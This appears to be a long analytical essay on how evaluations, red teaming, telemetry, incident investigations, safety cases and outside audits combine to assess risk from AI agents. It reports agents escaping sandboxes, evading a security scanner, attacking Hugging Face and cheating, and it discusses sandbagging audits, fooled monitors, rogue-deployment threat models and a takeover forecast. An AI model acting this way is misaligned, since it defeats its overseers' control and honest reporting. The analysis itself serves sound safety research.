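Evaluations can provide rates because evaluators know how many runs they carried out. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article about METR's report, says that 16 per cent of successful runs on the hardest evaluation tasks involved cheating. That rate can't be applied to ordinary work because it covers only successful runs on difficult tests.

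Companies could roughly estimate how many incidents they miss by having two teams search the same records separately. If one team finds 30 incidents, the other finds 24, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 24 / 12, or 60. Together the teams found 42, so about 18 would remain undiscovered. The estimate assumes that incidents found by one team are no easier for the other to find. But both teams will probably find the obvious incidents and miss the subtle ones, so the true total is likely to be higher.

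### The access and records that an inquiry needs

In July 2026, shortly before it began work at OpenAI, METR proposed a standard for such inquiries. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, companies would keep systematic records of incidents, and independent researchers would lead investigations of the most serious ones or at least review them in depth. The investigations would seek to establish what motivated the agents and how training and deployment had produced those motives. METR expected full investigations to take weeks or months and narrower ones to provide basic facts sooner.

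The table compares the proposal with what METR and Redwood could do at OpenAI.

| METR's proposal | The Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that led the attack |
| Read complete transcripts or reconstruct the incidents | About 1,300 transcripts, with a little over 90% of activity on the main board |
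| Interview staff | Spoke with nine researchers in some depth |
| Search training data for similar behaviour | Outside the scope |
| Remove parts of the training data and measure the effect | Outside the scope |
| Judge whether planned repairs would address the cause | Outside the scope |

The investigators had reasonable access for reconstructing events but very little for finding causes, so it would be fairer to judge their work as the quick initial inquiry The Decoder describes than as a full investigation that fell short. Because OpenAI still has the research model in storage, a later team could in principle run the missing experiments, perhaps on OpenAI's premises and without a network connection.

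The difficulties at OpenAI also suggest which records developers should keep. Each action should have its own timestamp. Each message should identify the agent that sent it, so that investigators don't have to search 1,300 transcripts to find the author. Developers should also store each machine's recent history somewhere that a reset won't erase, since METR estimates that resets removed the records of 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity after they found the board. The append-only logs recommended after records were lost at Anthropic would help prevent falsification, provided that something other than the agent writes the entries.

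Companies that use someone else's model also depend on the developer to keep it available. If the coding agent misuses a password in March and the developer retires that version of the model in April, the company may have complete logs but no way to rerun the task. It could ask the developer to agree in advance to keep old versions available for investigations, and to preserve the developer's records of the agent's work when the company reports an incident.

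## How the four methods work together

If investigators find that the coding agent used the administrator password because the approved route was down, an evaluator can turn the outage into a repeatable test. A red team can vary the outage until the agent misbehaves in a new way, and engineers can then build a detector for that behaviour and run it over old logs. The logs record how often such outages happen, so the evaluator can judge how closely the test resembles real use. After a repair, the evaluator reruns the test to check whether the repair worked.

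*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a formal version of this cycle. A company lists everything its agent can do and records the risks of each ability in a register. It then uses the register to set the agent's permissions, test scenarios and monitoring rules. This is a proposed design, so it can guide a company's planning but does not establish how much risk the cycle removes.

### One full cycle at OpenAI

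OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a cycle with a real model, built to work on a single problem for very long periods. While employees were using it in a limited, monitored trial, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub. Instead of giving up as earlier models had, it spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and made the submission. In another case, it got past a security scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable.

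OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It also found that its models retained instructions less well over long runs, and trained the model to retain them better. Because the old controls checked one action at a time, OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the original cases with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. OpenAI judged the actions they missed to be low in severity.

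The account gives no counts, and the replays used the kind of failure the safeguards were built to catch. A replayed model also did not always repeat its original action. OpenAI has better evidence from several weeks of renewed use, in which it saw no serious circumvention. But it published this on July 20, 2026, the day it discovered its own role in the Hugging Face breach. The company had learned the right lesson about persistent models but had not applied it everywhere it ran them, since the breach came from an evaluation system that it reportedly did not monitor by default.

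thezvi objects to the cycle itself, arguing that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". A patch may remove the behaviour that people noticed and leave the tendency behind it. A developer can partly check for this by keeping some incidents away from the engineers who make the repair. If the repaired agent also behaves well in those cases, the engineers have probably fixed more than the symptoms they were shown. The evidence is modest when there are few cases, though. With ten held-back cases and no failures, the failure rate in similar cases could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

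### How much extra layers help

Developers often use several layers of protection so that one can catch what another misses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers that "reduce dependence on any single safeguard", and OpenAI assesses at each stage from training to release whether the combination is sufficient. That depends on how often the layers fail together.

Suppose evaluation, red teaming and telemetry each miss 20 per cent of problems. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, of problems. If instead half of each method's misses have a shared cause, all three miss the same 10 per cent of problems. Each method still misses 20 per cent overall, because it also misses one in nine of the other 90 per cent. If those remaining misses are independent, all three coincide on only about 0.1 per cent of the total. About 10.1 per cent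 of problems therefore go undetected, nearly 13 times as many as in the first case.

| Arrangement | Problems that escape, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Three methods, independent misses | 80 |
| Three methods, a shared cause hides 10% of problems | 1,012 |
| A fourth method is added with the same blind spot | 1,001 |
| The shared cause is halved instead | 513 |

A developer whose methods share a blind spot therefore gains almost nothing by adding another method with the same one. The developer can't detect a shared blind spot from each method's miss rate alone, because that rate is 20 per cent in both of the first two rows.

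Developers can look for shared failures by planting flaws and recording which methods miss each one. If an evaluation and a monitor each miss 20 of 100 planted flaws, and their misses are independent, about four flaws should go undetected by both. If both miss the same 12, those misses probably share a cause, and engineers should find out what the 12 flaws have in common.

### Where shared failures come from

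Using AI models to check other AI models can give different methods the same blind spots. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Automated investigators already examine its monitoring alerts, and it has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its sandboxes. This allows far more checking than people could do, but if the agent, the attacker and the investigator are versions of one model, they may all miss a route that a different model would try. They may also agree too readily about what is acceptable, as METR found when its analysis agents adopted the point of view of the agents that had attacked Hugging Face.

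A model can also pass on its faults by grading other models or producing data to train them. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers be able to trace all such uses of a model that turns out to be misaligned. Without such a record, a developer might retire the model but still rely on its judgements.

Several methods depend on the same chain of thought. Monitors read it for signs of misconduct, evaluators for signs that the model has recognised a test, and investigators for motives. OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable, and it wants monitorability to be the main criterion for letting a model cross the first of a proposed series of capability limits. If a new model wrote less about its intentions, all three groups could report an improvement even if the model behaved no better.

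Missing logs have a similar effect. If nothing records the build machine's network connections, the detector cannot flag a suspicious one and investigators cannot reconstruct it. Evaluators who build tests from past work will also omit such connections. Anthropic's eleven-month gap was less damaging because the raw transcripts survived and staff could examine them later.

Methods that share a threat model can all miss the same problem. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployments of its frontier models and on training runs, which it considered its highest-risk work, but the attack came from an evaluation. The AGENTSAFE design has the same weakness because the company derives its permissions, tests and monitoring rules from the risk register, so all three will omit any risk that nobody entered there. A company could reduce the problem by having its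 red team write a separate list of risks before reading the register.

Finally, the same managers may decide how long evaluators have, which red-team findings engineers repair and whether an alert justifies a pause, so a deadline could shorten the tests and the investigation in the same week. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes David Robinson, a former employee who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as saying that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson's account can't establish how often a deadline weakened a safety decision, but it fits the account of the two employees who warned executives about monitoring before July.

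### Estimating what nobody found

The calculation described earlier for two teams of reviewers also works for two methods. Biologists call it capture-recapture and use it to estimate animal populations. Suppose telemetry finds 40 incidents in a year, a separate human review finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. Telemetry found 12 of the reviewers' 30, or 40 per cent. If it also found 40 per cent of all incidents, there were about 100. The two lists contain 58 different incidents, so both methods missed about 42.

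Even if the two methods are independent, chance alone means the total could be anywhere from about 65 to 130. A more serious problem, as with the two teams, is that both methods tend to detect the same kinds of incident. A failed login that sets off an alarm is also easy for a reviewer to recognise, while both methods may miss a plausible false statement in a long report. The table shows how this could produce exactly the same lists.

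| Type of incident | True number | Found by telemetry | Found by reviewers | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Subtle | 100 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| All | 140 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

Within each type, the two methods find incidents independently. When the types are combined, the methods overlap more than independent methods would, because most of the overlap comes from the obvious incidents. The company would therefore estimate 100 incidents when there were 140, and 42 unseen when there were 82. It could avoid this error by estimating each type separately, if it knew how to sort the incidents. But no estimate of this kind covers incidents that neither method could ever find. Another 50 incidents on a machine with no logs would not change any figure in the last three columns.

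Other errors make the estimate too high. If staff fail to realise that an alert and a reviewer's note describe the same incident, they will undercount the overlap and overestimate the total. The same happens if the methods catch different kinds of incident, with telemetry catching intrusions and people catching lies. In practice, reviewers often start from the alerts, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate more likely to be too low, so it is best treated as a rough minimum.

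METR's planned inquiry at OpenAI could provide a useful second list. It will examine the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. thezvi reports that METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed. METR will also have access to the monitoring records. If it wants to estimate how much misbehaviour both it and OpenAI missed, it should finish at least one search before reading them.

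### METR's assessment of rogue deployments

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* shows how an assessor can apply different methods to one claim. It covers the agents in use inside four companies from February 16 to March 16, 2026, rather than a single model at release. METR assessed whether those agents could start a rogue deployment, which runs without human knowledge or permission, and keep it going when people tried to stop it.

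To assess the agents' means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It also asked the companies how they used their agents. When progress was easy to check, agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an adversary would do.

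METR drew its evidence on motive largely from incidents, along with the companies' own red teaming and the incentives that training had created. It put little weight on propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations of misalignment. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

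To assess opportunity, METR combined the companies' descriptions of their monitoring, David Rein's attacks on Anthropic's monitors, and tests of how well models perform without written reasoning. The monitors could be fooled, but probably not by agents that had to write out their plans where the monitors could read them.

METR therefore judged that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but not highly robust ones, because they could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or kept one running through a high-priority effort to shut it down.

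A rogue deployment requires all three conditions, so an assessor can rule it out by showing that any one is absent. METR could not do this for small rogue deployments. For robust ones, it relied on the agents lacking the means. Tests alone are poor at establishing such an upper limit on ability, so METR's reports of how agents performed in the companies' everyday work were useful additional evidence. An agent that was good at stealth in the tests would have been more worrying than one that was good only at programming.

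Some of the evidence about both motive and monitoring came from the companies' own records. If a company had overlooked a serious incident, METR would have had less evidence of motive, and the company's monitoring would probably have looked better. Red teaming was particularly useful because Rein could find weaknesses that did not appear in those records, but he tested only Anthropic's systems.

The July incident partly tests METR's March conclusion. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not quite a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started them, but the company did not know what hundreds of them were doing. They got back onto the internet after the first repair, and responders did not begin shutting down the runs until July 19. This is consistent with METR's view that agents could not withstand a determined response, but that view offers little reassurance until someone decides to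 respond. METR also expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so its March conclusion should not reassure anyone about agents in December.

### Stating the argument in a safety case

A safety case makes it easier to see which conclusions depend on the same evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) limits the safety argument to deployment in a given context. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and stating the conditions it will operate in. If the boundary is too narrow, they miss risks they are responsible for. A safety case covering only the models and sandboxes in OpenAI's July evaluation would have left out the shared package server.

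OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes technical guidelines on alignment, containment and monitoring, and notes that they do not cover deployment. Written as claims, the guidelines might look like this:

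| Claim about the training run | Evidence the proposal asks for | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model seldom tries to take misaligned actions | Alignment tests, with a record of how often the model recognises them | It may recognise a test without mentioning it |
| It could not reach outside systems if it tried | Red-teaming of the sandbox and of every service the model could touch | A later version of the model may find a new route |
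| Monitors would catch an attempt in time | Live monitoring with high recall, and alerts that can pause the run | Recall for unfamiliar behaviour is uncertain |
| Investigators could establish what happened | Transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite | The harness may not have recorded every action |

In this form, a reviewer can see that the claims about alignment and monitoring both depend on the model's written reasoning. The proposal tries to protect that reasoning by hiding it from automated graders during training. It also calls for a threshold for test recognition, above which the developer would have to stop and improve the tests before relying on their results.

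The operational guidelines partly address the problem of shared managers. According to IT之家, the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each review the case, and any of them could veto the run. A serious alert that nobody acknowledged in time would pause training automatically. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi writes that the proposal also includes written dissents, in which people set out beforehand how a run might go wrong. A veto is more useful if the person who holds it has read the strongest case against going ahead. However, all the reviewers would still work for the same company and might want the same release.

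thezvi considers the full proposal much better than current practice but doubts that it would add up to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He worries that a list of known risks will leave out the important one, and wants developers to treat an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard prevents it. That second suggestion would be cheap and useful. If the coding agent tries a stray password and the server refuses the login, the safeguard has worked, but the claim that the agent does not try is false.

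Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, raises the more basic objection that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under heavy pressure to approve, and companies could end up taking the same risks with the reviewers' approval. He accepts the need for risk assessment but wants restrictions on AI development that do not depend on auditors finding a particular model dangerous.

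UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also warns that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge during development, which supports OpenAI's decision to start with training. Westover is probably right that a safety case can't yet justify great confidence in the most capable models, because the evidence in it is too weak. But weak evidence is easier to notice when each claim has its support written beside it, and a company can use a safety case for that purpose without treating it as permission to proceed.

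### When the methods disagree

The coding agent may pass all its tests and then misuse a credential at work even if the tests were sound. Suppose the developer ran 1,000 independent tests and found no misuse, and the company then finds three cases in 100,000 real runs. At that rate, the chance of 1,000 clean tests is about 97 per cent, so the two results are consistent. If the company instead finds misuse in 1 per cent of real runs, that chance falls to about one in 23,000, and the tests almost certainly differ from real use in some way that matters.

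Engineers can look for the difference by rerunning the incident in the test environment and changing one thing at a time. They might restore the company's long prompt, extend the time limit or make the planted credential look less like bait. At OpenAI, the long-running model had exposed a difference in persistence, and the company paused access while it built tests that reflected that difference. Pausing was sensible because the clean results no longer supported the claim OpenAI had based on them.

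The opposite disagreement occurs when a model does badly in tests but has caused no incidents in use. OpenAI faced something close to this with GPT-6.1 Astra, whose planned release it cancelled in September. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more willing to go ahead without permission. OpenAI did not need to wait for customers to confirm this. A developer might reasonably discount a bad result if it can show that the test conditions don't arise in use, but a lack of incidents is weak evidence of that when few people have used the model.

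A lack of alerts is weaker evidence that nothing went wrong once a red team has shown how to get past the monitors. If a test attack on a build machine produces no alert, engineers should check old logs for the same pattern before they treat last year's lack of alerts as reassuring. They may find that nobody used the weakness, or that the logs could not have recorded it, in which case the company does not know whether anyone did.

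When the methods disagree, the company should give most weight to the one that observed the behaviour directly, and then try to explain why the others missed it. Counting how many methods gave a good result can mislead, because three clean results may all depend on one model's written reasoning, while the single bad result comes from a server log that the agent could not edit. Until the company has an explanation, it could let the agent keep repairing builds during the day, with an engineer approving each login, and stop the unsupervised runs at night.

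## What external and informal risk analysis can and cannot replace

Keeping full logs, running thousands of tests and investigating every incident is expensive. The company with the coding agent could instead hire a consultant, read what independent experts think of the model, or ask its most experienced engineer whether the agent seems safe. Whether their judgment could replace the four methods depends largely on what they can see.

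The distinction between internal and external risk analysis is often confused with the distinction between formal and informal analysis. Analysts work both inside and outside the developer, and in both places some follow a stated procedure that other people could repeat and some rely on argument and intuition.

| | Stated procedure | Argument and intuition |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the developer | OpenAI replays recorded runs to test a safeguard | On-call staff advise that a run can continue |
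| Outside the developer | METR rates each claim in an Anthropic risk report | A blogger comments on a risk report |

A formal risk report can rely on informal judgement by insiders. When Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it based its judgement about the limits of the model's abilities mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In the final results, none of them thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), three had first said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR, in its formal external review, thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them.

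### Four levels of outside access

Public documents offer the lowest level of access. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's 186-page document of that name, identifies what changed since the previous edition. Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because models had saturated its best tests. A careful reader can find changes like these, and sometimes a contradiction, but could not have found the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers before Anthropic disclosed it.

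The next level is use of the public model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, in which the auditor can query a system and see its outputs, because this gives concrete evidence about the system itself. It also argues that the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. The results are less representative for agents, because an outsider who tests the coding agent's model uses a different harness and prompt from those in the deployed agent.

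Some developers let outsiders review a risk report alongside private evidence, and a few have let them work on site with staff and internal systems.

| What the analyst can use | Example | What the analyst can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Commentary on a risk report | That the developer's argument has changed or has a gap |
| The public model | An independent benchmark | What the model can do, or tends to do, in the tester's set-up |
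| A risk report with private evidence | METR's reviews of Anthropic | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion, provided the evidence is accurate |
| Systems and staff on the premises | David Rein's attacks on Anthropic's monitors | That a particular safeguard fails, or how a particular incident happened |

Access also varies within a level. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) separates access to the model, information about it, and time. An evaluator with white-box access can examine a model's internal workings and retrain it, while grey-box access covers only some of the internals. Deep access is of limited use without enough time. Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper argues that with more access, evaluators would miss fewer dangerous abilities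 and could rerun tests that had overstated an ability.

These levels describe access to a model. An evaluator could have the complete model and still not know whether the developer's monitors were switched on. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance about a whole company:

- At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system, with a limited amount of private information.
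- At the second, they spend at least several months, read internal documents and logs, and interview staff in several departments.
- The third is a multiyear engagement in which auditors can examine anything that concerns them.
- At the fourth, they verify continuously and could detect an active attempt to deceive them.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the first level was achievable immediately. They expected the second to be possible by mid-year and thought the top two were not yet feasible. Auditors at the first two levels can find mistakes but are unlikely to detect deliberate deception, so an outside review today is mostly useful when the developer is honest.

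### The argument against substitution

The case against replacing internal evidence with outside or informal analysis has three premises.

Claims about deployed risk depend on rates, configurations and causes. To decide whether a coding agent can work unsupervised, a company needs to know how often the agent misuses credentials, with which prompt and permissions, and why. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways an audit can go wrong by examining only part of the picture. An auditor may study a company's best-behaved system and miss a riskier one, which they call portfolio blindness. The company may change a tool or filter after the audit, which is configuration drift. Or the product may be secure while the servers that store the model are not. The Hugging Face breach fits portfolio blindness, since an unreleased research model did most of the damage and an audit of OpenAI's public products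 would not have covered it.

An outsider can show that a failure is possible without knowing how often it happens, so outside analysis is much better for refuting safety claims than for supporting them.

The second premise, that the evidence lies in internal records and systems, is mostly true, but those records and systems don't always belong to the model's developer. The company that runs the coding agent has its own network logs, which the developer can't see, so the developer is an outsider to that deployment. Victims hold evidence too. Hugging Face found the intrusion in its own systems before OpenAI knew about it.

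The third premise is that without those records, an analyst can reason only from prior beliefs and whatever the developer chooses to disclose. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an agent has a serious problem, and the developer's internal tests would find such a problem 80 per cent of the time. The developer reports no problem. If it always discloses what it finds, the chance falls to about 17 per cent. If it discloses only half of what it finds, the chance falls to about 38 per cent. If it never discloses problems, the chance stays at 50 per cent. Readers of public documents usually don't know which of these disclosure policies the developer follows.

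Some of the best evidence for this premise comes from Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who investigated the attack on Hugging Face. In a personal post after the inquiry, she listed what she had believed when she had only public accounts to go on. She thought a few agents had broken out separately, or one agent had started several others. She suspected that reports of agents leaving notes for each other were garbled. She also thought the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tasks. She wrote that the records showed she was wrong on all three points.

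Cotra works on this kind of risk and had recently led a study of it at four companies, so lack of expertise is not a good explanation for these mistakes. She had based her expectations on earlier, much smaller incidents. One person's experience can't establish how often experts make such mistakes, and people write posts about being surprised more often than about being right. But her experience suggests that expertise is a poor substitute for records when agents do something new.

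If the premises hold, analysts without internal evidence can't establish a rate, confirm a configuration or identify a cause. This doesn't imply that analysts must work for the developer, because an outsider with the logs is in a better position than an employee without them.

### What METR found with private evidence

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show what changed when outsiders could ask for evidence. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, which Anthropic defined as misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR agreed with that conclusion after a review of about ten weeks, in which it read the unredacted report, a critique by one of Anthropic's own teams, samples of test data and internal evidence about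 the models' abilities.

METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought. Such pressure can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could hardly have discovered the problem by testing the model, since the evidence was in Anthropic's training records. Anthropic had those records but did not check them closely enough until METR asked.

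METR had limited means of checking Anthropic's answers. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's checklist answers, but had interviewed only one by publication. It found no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computation went into the models. The review is good evidence that Anthropic's argument stood up to informed questions, but weaker evidence that every fact behind it was correct.

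METR asked more than two dozen questions for its review of the Opus 4.6 report, published in March 2026. Some answers were reassuring. For example, an automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks, but Anthropic had people do a basic check that those tasks looked no worse than the rest. Anthropic also told METR that one of its covert sabotage experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably less capable of covert sabotage than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught.

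METR again agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was much less satisfied with the support for that conclusion. It marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its alignment assessment. METR thought the model could probably recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and it knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

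METR said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable, but it means part of METR's confidence came from customers' experience and not from Anthropic's report. A reviewer who has to judge the next model before release won't have that experience to draw on. It is also weak evidence about covert sabotage inside Anthropic, which customers would have no way to notice.

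Outsiders also learned from the review that Anthropic's Claude Code monitoring had only 10 per cent coverage, which METR recommended raising to nearly 100. A monitor that examines a random tenth of sessions has a 90 per cent chance of missing a single bad session and about a 35 per cent chance of missing all of ten, even if it detects every bad session it examines. Testing the model alone, however thoroughly, would not have revealed the low coverage.

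METR was more critical in May. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the claim that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research, in any field, was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported this claim, though the risk could still have been very low. Anthropic planned to revise the section, and METR (2026) said it would review the section again if changes in the public version materially affected its opinion. METR therefore published both its original review and an updated one. This lets readers see some of what the outside review changed, which they can't do when a developer only thanks its reviewers.

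### Access to a model without its records

In its 2025 report, Anthropic also cited experiments, including the hidden-objective experiment, in which auditors had to find behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. METR accepted that auditors had caught these behaviours but thought Anthropic might be overstating the result. The behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger, so METR was not surprised that auditors detected them, especially auditors who could read the training data. It wanted to know whether Anthropic would catch something rarer or more sophisticated.

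In a later and harder experiment, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team trained five models, some of which would deliberately underperform in tests (sandbag). A second team, acting as evaluators, had to identify the sandbagging models. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours and could examine the models' internal workings but could not train them. They classified one of the five models correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they found a sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

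The red team had built the models to defeat these evaluators, so the test was probably harder than most real audits. The experiment also had only one team of evaluators, so it can't provide a reliable detection rate. Deeper access to a model did help, but it was not enough. The evaluators had not seen the red team's training records, which would probably have let them settle the question in an afternoon. An outside auditor may learn more from the training records than from another month with the model.

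### What outsiders notice

Insiders with complete records still miss things, which is a good argument for outside analysis. Anthropic's mistake about its training is one example. Another is Opus 4.6's cheating, which METR found without needing private evidence. While measuring time horizons, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The infrastructure and detection methods differed, so the increase may be partly an artefact. But on another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10 per cent of runs, probably more than twice its predecessor's rate. METR also drew on other groups' published research, which had found deceptive behaviour when the model ran a simulated vending business.

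Outsiders bring different tasks, and they have not spent months getting used to a model's habits. A developer's staff may also have fixed the problems their own tests found, which in effect trains the model for those tests. A new test from someone else avoids this problem. METR recommended that Anthropic set aside some alignment tests and never use them to improve a model. An outside group that keeps its tests private provides a similar safeguard without relying on the developer's self-restraint.

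Developers also have an interest in releasing models on time, and an employee who finds a serious problem may delay a colleague's launch. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where they say commercial pressure overrode safety concerns under a system that let the manufacturer do much of its own certification. Complete logs don't help if the people reading them would prefer to find nothing. This objection supports giving outsiders the internal evidence, but it doesn't show that they could assess risk without it.

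Some decisions also don't require a failure rate. The company can refuse to give its coding agent an administrator password without knowing how often the agent would misuse it. An outsider may reasonably say that a developer hasn't justified a claim of safety, and may want restrictions until it does. But the missing justification doesn't entitle the outsider to claim a specific rate, such as one misuse of credentials per thousand runs.

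### What informal judgement adds

Formal methods need a list of things to look for, and much of the work of writing that list is informal. Someone who has read about a burglary, or worked in a badly run accounts department, thinks of a way the agent could go wrong, and an engineer turns it into a test. In 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), the podcast host Rob Wiblin goes through METR's study of four companies and adds a worry that he says is not in it. Companies use their own models to monitor those same models, which might overlook one another's misconduct. Wiblin had no special access, but he suggests a good way for a developer to check for this, which is to show the monitor invented cases that it ought to flag.

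Informal judgement can also fill a gap where nobody has a measurement. After three weeks of attacking Anthropic's monitoring, David Rein suspected that about five to 20 basic vulnerabilities remained, according to 80,000 Hours. He thought a seriously misaligned model would probably get away with any one action, but that Anthropic would catch it within days, or weeks at most, because it would need to take so many actions. These estimates did not come from an experiment, but they are more useful than having none, because an engineer deciding whether to keep looking for vulnerabilities would act differently if the estimate were zero or 200.

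Cotra's own post went beyond the agreed scope of the METR and Redwood report on Hugging Face and included less certain judgements. She wrote that, compared with the cheating developers had disclosed six months earlier, the incident felt like more than half of the way to AI systems taking full control. She thought agents would probably be capable of setting up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company within another six months, roughly by the end of February 2027. From there, she thought, the agents might bring in later, more capable models, weaken the company's monitoring and gain influence as staff handed over more of their work. She also doubted that the next warning would be as clear.

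None of this follows from the transcripts alone. The claim about being halfway has no defined scale, so two people could agree on every fact in the report and still disagree on whether to put the incident at 5 per cent or 60. Cotra seems to have recognised that readers needed more, because she added an explanation after they asked questions. The forecast about rogue deployments is easier to assess because it has a date and describes an ability that evaluators could test for, although a successful hidden deployment would be hard to find.

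Cotra's judgement adds a view of where the trend leads and why a reader should care, which the formal report could not provide. METR's four-company study had made a similar forecast, but Cotra gave a mechanism, and each step suggests a question for developers. One is whether a new model would join a group of misbehaving agents if it came across one. OpenAI's test with a simulated message board already measures something close to that. Another is whether agents could change the monitor that watches them, and how long it would take anyone to notice. A company that dismissed the post because it contains no new data would miss these questions, though entering "50 per cent" in a risk register would be a worse mistake.

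The company's experienced engineer is in much the same position. If she says the agent "feels wrong" on Friday nights, someone should check the logs from those nights, but her saying it feels fine is not a reason to stop keeping logs.

### The terms on which outsiders get in

Outsiders need the developer's permission to see private evidence, and the conditions attached can affect what the public learns. METR is unusually open about the conditions it works under. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's Opus 4.6 review but did not, and the only redaction was a rewording of one minor point. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact only sensitive information.

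The study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went some way towards that. Its terms were better in some respects and worse in others.

| | Review of the Opus 4.6 report | Four-company pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Could a company block publication? | Yes | Not the public report, though it controlled which of its private information appeared |
| Would readers know if it tried? | Probably, since METR could say publicly that a review was under way | No, since a company could leave without METR saying so |
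| Would readers know about redactions? | METR could say if there were any | Only if METR thought them highly relevant to its conclusions |

Companies' right to leave silently could bias the results even if every sentence in the report is accurate. Suppose six companies join a study and the two with the weakest monitoring withdraw. The report then describes only the other four, and readers take them as typical of the industry. Nothing indicates that this happened in METR's pilot, but the pilot's terms would have prevented readers from finding out.

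METR also says that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions. It objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, for information and not for approval, and made minor edits in response. METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

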